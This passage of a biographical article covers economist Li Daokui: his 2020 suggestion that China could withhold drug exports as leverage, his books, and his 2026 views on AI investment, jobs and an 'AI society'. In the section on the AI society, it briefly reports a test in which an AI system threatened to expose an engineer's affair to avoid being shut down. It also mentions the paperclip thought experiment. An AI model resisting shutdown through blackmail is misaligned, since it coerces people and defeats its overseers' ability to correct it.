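Li made his most controversial public comment at a press event on 26 August 2020, when the United States was restricting sales of computer chips to Chinese companies. He said China could respond by limiting its supply of medicines. According to CGTN's *Chinese expert says drug exports can be used as leverage against U.S* (2020), he said more than 90% of the raw materials for vitamins and antibiotics came from China. He added that China would "not take the lead in doing this". He also said it would be "economic terrorism" for the United States to cut Chinese banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments.

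Zhou reported in *China debates cutting US access to drugs as hostilities spike* that the idea had no official backing. Li told the newspaper he meant that the two countries depended on each other and could not separate their economies. That fairly describes part of what he said, but it does not make the remark harmless, since a threat to withhold medicines works only if the other side depends on them. The remark was not a slip of the tongue, because in 2019 he had also suggested restricting antibiotic exports.

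Other Chinese scholars objected. Shi Yinhong, an adviser to the State Council, told Zhou that the plan would fail and encourage Washington to do more to block Chinese technology companies. Zha argued in *Weaponising China's export of medicines is wrong, immoral and should be denounced* that everyone has a right to medicines, and that restrictions would drive foreign drug makers out of China and hurt Chinese patients.

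China's hold over American drug supplies is also hard to measure. CGTN reported Li's figure as covering the ingredients of vitamins and antibiotics, but Taiwan News reported it much more broadly, as 90% of the essential ingredients that American drug companies use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Dependence on Pharmaceutical Products From China* found that China accounted for 13.4% of shipment entries for imported drugs and biological products in 2018. This figure understates the dependence, because India gets nearly three-quarters of the ingredients for its generic drugs from China and exports the finished medicines. The true share is unknown because no reliable register of ingredients exists.

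### Books

Tsinghua lists 16 books by Li since 2007, nearly all in Chinese. Many are about China's rise as a great power, and one from 2013 is about making the yuan an international currency.

His 2015 book is about what China can learn from Germany, whose "social market economy" combines competition between private firms with generous social insurance. Li had written articles on the "five pillars" of the German model and on how it developed. He also sits on a Chinese-German economic advisory committee. Germany is a useful example for a Chinese reformer because its economy is successful and gives the state a larger role than America's does. But its system developed alongside independent courts, free trade unions and competitive elections, which China can't easily adopt.

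Li's book on the economic lessons of forty years of reform appeared in Chinese in 2020 and in English in 2021. The Chinese edition won a first prize from Beijing's city government in 2020 and another from the Ministry of Education in 2024. These are high honours, but the book is partly about the record of the governments that awarded them.

*China's World View*, published in January 2024, was Li's first full-length book for a Western audience, according to Law & Liberty's *A Friendly China?*. He tries to show that China is no threat to America. He explains how the Communist Party is organised and governs, and argues that most political tension comes from foreigners misunderstanding how China sees the world. He describes a "respect-centred diplomacy", in which Beijing mainly wants other countries to treat it with respect. But he also asks how many friends China really has and how many of its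 neighbours are comfortable with its rise, according to Sivers's reading notes, also titled *China's World View*.

The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025) found the book refreshing because Li is part of the Chinese system. It praised his detailed account of government but noted that he defends authoritarian rule. Thangam, in *Book Review*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, saw Li's closeness to the system as a weakness. He thought the book presented the Party's preferred picture, mostly of the economy, and did not fulfil its promise to help prevent conflict. Quillette's *Know Thine Enemy* (2025) called Li's account "naive and myopic" and argued that Americans had been too slow to recognise the danger from China.

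In Noahpinion's *Chinasplaining will backfire*, the economics writer Noah Smith rejected the idea that Westerners would like China more if they understood it better. They may understand its policies well enough and dislike them. The Chinese scholars who condemned Li's remark about medicines, for example, had no trouble understanding it. One endorser on NetGalley, a site for advance copies, makes a more modest case for the book, that knowing how a rival sees the world is useful whether or not that view is right. This is easier to defend, but it gives up Li's hope that understanding will make people less afraid.

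A former student of Li's, writing in China Books Review's *Office Hours*, said he enjoys being close to China's leaders without belonging to the Party and presents himself as a loyal but sometimes inconvenient truth-teller. The reviewer also recalled a basic lesson of economics, that people's behaviour shows what they want better than their words do. That applies to governments too. Li can explain how Chinese officials see their own aims, but a foreign government deciding how far to trust Beijing will also look at Beijing's actions.

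## Views on artificial intelligence

Li's comments on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 combined his interests in government rivalry and workers' fortunes. On 8 July he discussed AI on stage with Joe Weinman at a finance conference run by the Beijing News. Weinman is a technology strategist, best known for his work on the economics of cloud computing, and founded the International Institute for Future Industries, according to Long and Bi (2026), in *Sino-U.S. Cooperation Essential for World*. The newspaper published an edited transcript, *李稻葵对话乔·韦曼* (2026) ("Li Daokui in Dialogue with Joe Weinman"). Its headline uses Weinman's description of AI as humanity's "ultimate technology".

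### Investment

Li accepts that AI is following the same pattern as railways and the internet, in which investment came first, share prices rose and wider economic activity followed. But he thinks the demand is different this time. Internet companies mostly served consumers free of charge and built up traffic instead of income, whereas AI companies' main customers are firms and governments that pay. Governments pay because they don't want to fall behind in AI, and firms because they fear being driven out of business. He therefore sees little sign of a bubble and expects the boom to continue.

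Paying customers are a better sign than free users, but they do not rule out a bubble. Railways sold tickets from the start, and British railway shares still crashed in the 1840s. Later earnings still have to justify the money spent, and customers who buy AI mainly out of fear may stop if it does not help them.

Weinman agreed about the rivalry, but his description of it is also a reason for doubt. He compared AI companies to Lewis Carroll's Alice, who must run as hard as she can just to stay in place. No leading company dares to wait a few years for the technology to settle, so they are all buying chips and building data centres at the same time.

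A made-up example shows how this can lead to overinvestment. Two companies split a market worth 100 equally, and each can spend 30 on new data centres. If only one spends, it wins 90 of the market and keeps 60 after costs, while the other gets 10. If both spend, they still split the market equally and keep 20 each. Each company does better by spending, whatever its rival does, yet both would have had 50 if neither had spent. Spending leaves both better off only if the new data centres enlarge the market to more than 160. The chip makers receive real money whether or not the market grows that much, so real payments do not show whether the companies are overinvesting.

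The economist Zhang Ming describes something similar in *人工智能三问* (2026) ("Three Questions about AI"). He argues that AI companies compete in much the same way and cannot easily improve their algorithms in a short time, so they accumulate expensive computing power. He thinks AI has so far added to economic growth mainly through this capital spending. Nvidia and Oracle have profited from selling or renting out the equipment, but he sees little effect on most other companies' profits. He acknowledges that official output statistics may miss some of the benefits.

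Estimates of AI's eventual benefits vary widely. Peng Wensheng (2026), former head of the research institute of the investment bank CICC, compares several forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over ten years in *彭文生：AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* ("AI Is Not a Bubble, and Jobs Are Not a Great Worry"). The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated 0.07 percentage points. Philippe Aghion estimated 0.68 by a similar method, and 0.8 to 1.3 by comparison with electricity and information technology. A speaker who followed Peng at a forum expected 10 to 20 points. Acemoglu's method adds up the savings from tasks that AI can take over, and Peng notes that new tasks are much harder to measure. The economists' figures date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then.

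Government demand makes Li's forecast of a long boom more plausible, because a state that buys AI for its security may keep paying without a commercial return. But this demand does not make the investment sounder. Li's research on the soft budget constraint found that firms and banks take less care when they expect to be rescued, and an AI company that a government considers vital has good reason to expect a rescue.

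Weinman saw signs of overheating. He thought a short-term bubble mattered little to patient investors because the possible uses of AI were almost unlimited, but he warned that AI was not "magic dust" that immediately improves a firm's results. An investor with plenty of savings can tolerate a delay of several years much more easily than one who has borrowed.

### Jobs

Li said AI was already replacing people in accounting, the news media and some research jobs in China, and that many American firms were hiring more slowly because of it. He saw AI as different from earlier technologies because it replaces workers much faster than electricity or the internet did, and because it "only goes after its own people", starting with the programmers and computer engineers who created it. He worried about the effect on the families and mental health of people who had spent years in training.

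Other economists share his concern about speed. Xing Ziqiang, Morgan Stanley's chief China economist, told a forum in September that steam power, electricity and the internet took decades to reach firms and homes, giving workers two or three generations to adapt. He said AI may spread in about ten years (Pan, 2026, *AI会抢走我们的工作吗？*, "Will AI Take Our Jobs?").

Programmers may be among the first to suffer from AI, but Li's point about them is harder to reconcile with his own examples, since accountants and journalists did not create AI. Weinman added the example of interpreters, who used to sit in glass booths at the back of his talks in China. This time a free app had replaced them.

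Weinman also gave examples on the other side. AI is better than people at some lung cancer screening, yet the United States is short of radiologists because the population is ageing and many radiologists are retiring. Some companies blame AI for job cuts they made because they had hired too many people after the pandemic. Ford had just announced it would rehire workers after finding that their jobs involved many details AI could not handle.

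Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks AI mainly affects people who have not yet been hired. She said in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that companies prefer freezing recruitment to dismissing staff, and that overall employment remains stable. Many of the workers who lost their jobs soon found others. In November she warned against drawing a single conclusion about whether AI replaces labour, according to Caixin's *北大张丹丹：AI“替代”劳动力是个复杂命题* (2026). Xing likewise expects AI to make experienced workers more productive while entry-level work shrinks first.

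Li called for redesigned social protection to help workers move into new occupations. Unemployment insurance normally pays people who have lost a job, so it would do little for graduates who can't find a first one. If Zhang is right, the new system would have to cover people starting their careers as well as the trained engineers Li described.

Lu Ming of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that AI replaces abilities, not jobs. According to Pan, Lu distinguishes standard, repetitive abilities, which machines can take over, from human ones such as empathy, organisation and judgement. A job combines both, so it changes instead of disappearing. He expects services such as elderly care to keep relying on human workers, because customers' needs vary and each extra ability makes a machine more expensive.

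Ford's experience fits Lu's account, but an occupation can survive with far fewer people in it. Peng gives the example of a factory with four machines. If one worker can look after two machines, the factory needs two workers. If better technology lets one worker look after all four, it needs only one, and it will need two again only if demand grows enough to support eight machines. Lu's argument is therefore compatible with many of the job losses Li fears. Lu himself wants unemployment insurance to do more for people while they retrain.

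Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (2026) ("Preventing an AI 'Economic Singularity'") that AI had not yet caused a marked employment shock in China, though he sees pressure building. He estimates how many jobs are destroyed each year by subtracting the net increase in urban employment from the number of new urban jobs. Job creation has been fairly stable for more than a decade, while destruction has risen. This measure includes losses from industrial change and older kinds of automation, so it cannot show how many jobs AI has destroyed.

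Cai's finding does not refute Li's, because national figures cover hundreds of millions of workers and could change little even if accountants or programmers were badly affected. But Li's evidence was a list of occupations without numbers, which is not enough to support a claim about the whole economy.

Cai has also been much more specific than Li about what to do. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) reports that in June, three weeks before Li's conversation with Weinman, Cai proposed a large expansion of lifelong training, wages set by the cost of living, and pensions for all older people whether or not they had paid contributions. Li did not say who should receive support, how much or for how long. More detailed proposals from Li would be useful because he now sits on the expert committee for China's latest five-year plan.

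Neither economist has an easy answer on cost. Farquharson's *China's AI Jobs Problem* (2026) surveyed Chinese economists and found that many doubted that the government could pay for broader social security and retraining. One warned that reforms might take ten to twenty years. By then, job losses and lower wages could have reduced spending, which would push firms to replace even more workers. On 23 October, the State Council told local governments to be careful about the pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries. This may protect factory workers, but it does little for the programmers Li discusses.

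Li advised individuals to use AI tools every day and to study how people deal with one another. Half joking, he said nobody wanted to be led by AI, and he predicted that it would never replace leadership. At a Tencent event in September, he recalled hearing Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, argue convincingly before the 2016 election that Donald Trump was unlikely to win. Li concluded that judgement and persuasiveness are different things, in remarks that appeared in National Business Daily's *“有信息”和“会判断”是两码事* (2026) ("Having Information and Having Judgement Are Two Different Things"). AI makes charts and polished arguments much easier to produce, but it does not improve the judgement of the person presenting them.

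Peng's article helps explain how Li can be both optimistic about AI investment and worried about jobs. If AI does not replace people or make firms more efficient, the investment will disappoint, but there will be no wave of unemployment. If it replaces many workers, investors may get their returns while those workers lose their incomes. A firm that pays 1 million yuan a year for AI could recover the money by cutting five jobs that cost 200,000 yuan each. Rapid job losses would support Li's case for investment better than rivalry does, but they would also work against the recovery in workers' share of national income that his earlier research predicted.

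By the same reasoning, the mild effects on employment so far are less reassuring for investors. If Zhang and Cai are right that overall employment has barely changed, AI companies have yet to earn much of their return by replacing labour, but they could earn it in other ways. The firm in the example could keep its five workers and use AI to bring in another 1 million yuan of business. An ageing country may also have too few workers, in which case machines can fill vacancies without putting anyone out of work.

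Peng expects AI to replace office workers more slowly in China than in the United States because Chinese wages are lower. He is cautious about this argument because China, despite its cheaper labour, had more than 2 million industrial robots by the end of 2024, about five times the American total. He attributes this partly to the size of the Chinese market, which lowers the cost of spare parts and repairs. Something similar could happen with AI.

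### The AI society

Li believes that humans will soon live alongside an "AI society". He expects some AI programs to talk to people and others to manage infrastructure, run companies or look after data. He also expects the programs to deal with one another on their own. The idea of programs running companies seems to conflict with his prediction that AI will never replace leaders. In July he said his team was working on a large research project on the subject that summer. The team does not appear to have published the results yet.

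Li called AI a new species, distinct from natural ones such as humans, tigers and elephants, whose one defining feature is high intelligence. He thinks it may become self-aware. The comparison is a useful reminder that AI programs can behave in ways nobody planned. Unlike tigers, however, these programs are trained by companies and run on machines that somebody owns. Li spent years studying who controls a firm, but he said surprisingly little about who controls the AI society or who should pay when one of its members does harm.

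An AI does not need to be self-aware to be dangerous. Weinman described a test in which an AI system read simulated company emails and learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair. He also cited a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the Earth's resources. Both examples illustrate the alignment problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI's goals match what people really want.

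Li replied that the risk grows a millionfold when AIs link up by themselves, and gave no calculation. The number of possible links rises quickly, since 10 programs can form 45 pairs and 1,415 can form just over a million. But many links are harmless, and some programs could check others for mistakes, so the danger need not rise at the same rate. The risk is better defined in finance, where the Bank for International Settlements has warned that traders who use similar AI tools may all buy or sell together and worsen market swings, as National Business Daily noted. The market could crash even if each program worked properly.

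Li also argued that Western thinkers tend to assume that one species must conquer another, while Chinese thought favours coexistence and harmony between heaven, earth and humanity. This contrast is oversimplified. The alignment research Weinman described aims to make AI serve human purposes, not to defeat it. On 17 July, nine days after the conversation, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to Bai Xueshi (2026), in *人工智能经济学* ("The Economics of AI"), which is quite different from coexistence between two species. Li wants to prevent AI from harming people, which also requires some control over it, and he did not explain where coexistence would end and control begin.

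Li called for China and the United States to work together so that the AI society does not harm, threaten or destroy human society, and Weinman agreed. The two governments have since taken a small step in that direction. When their presidents met at the White House on 24 September, Xi proposed continuing their dialogue on AI and jointly guarding against its misuse, according to Fudan University's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward*. However, misuse usually means people doing harm with AI, and Li was also worried about what AI programs might do by themselves.

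The main obstacle to cooperation is the rivalry Li describes in his argument about investment. If governments are unwilling to fall behind, they will not readily slow down for safety, and each will suspect the other of cheating on any agreement to do so. Cooperation could start with steps that would not weaken either side's position, such as warning each other about accidents or comparing safety tests. Li did not say whether he had such modest steps in mind or wanted limits on the technology itself, which would be far harder to agree on.
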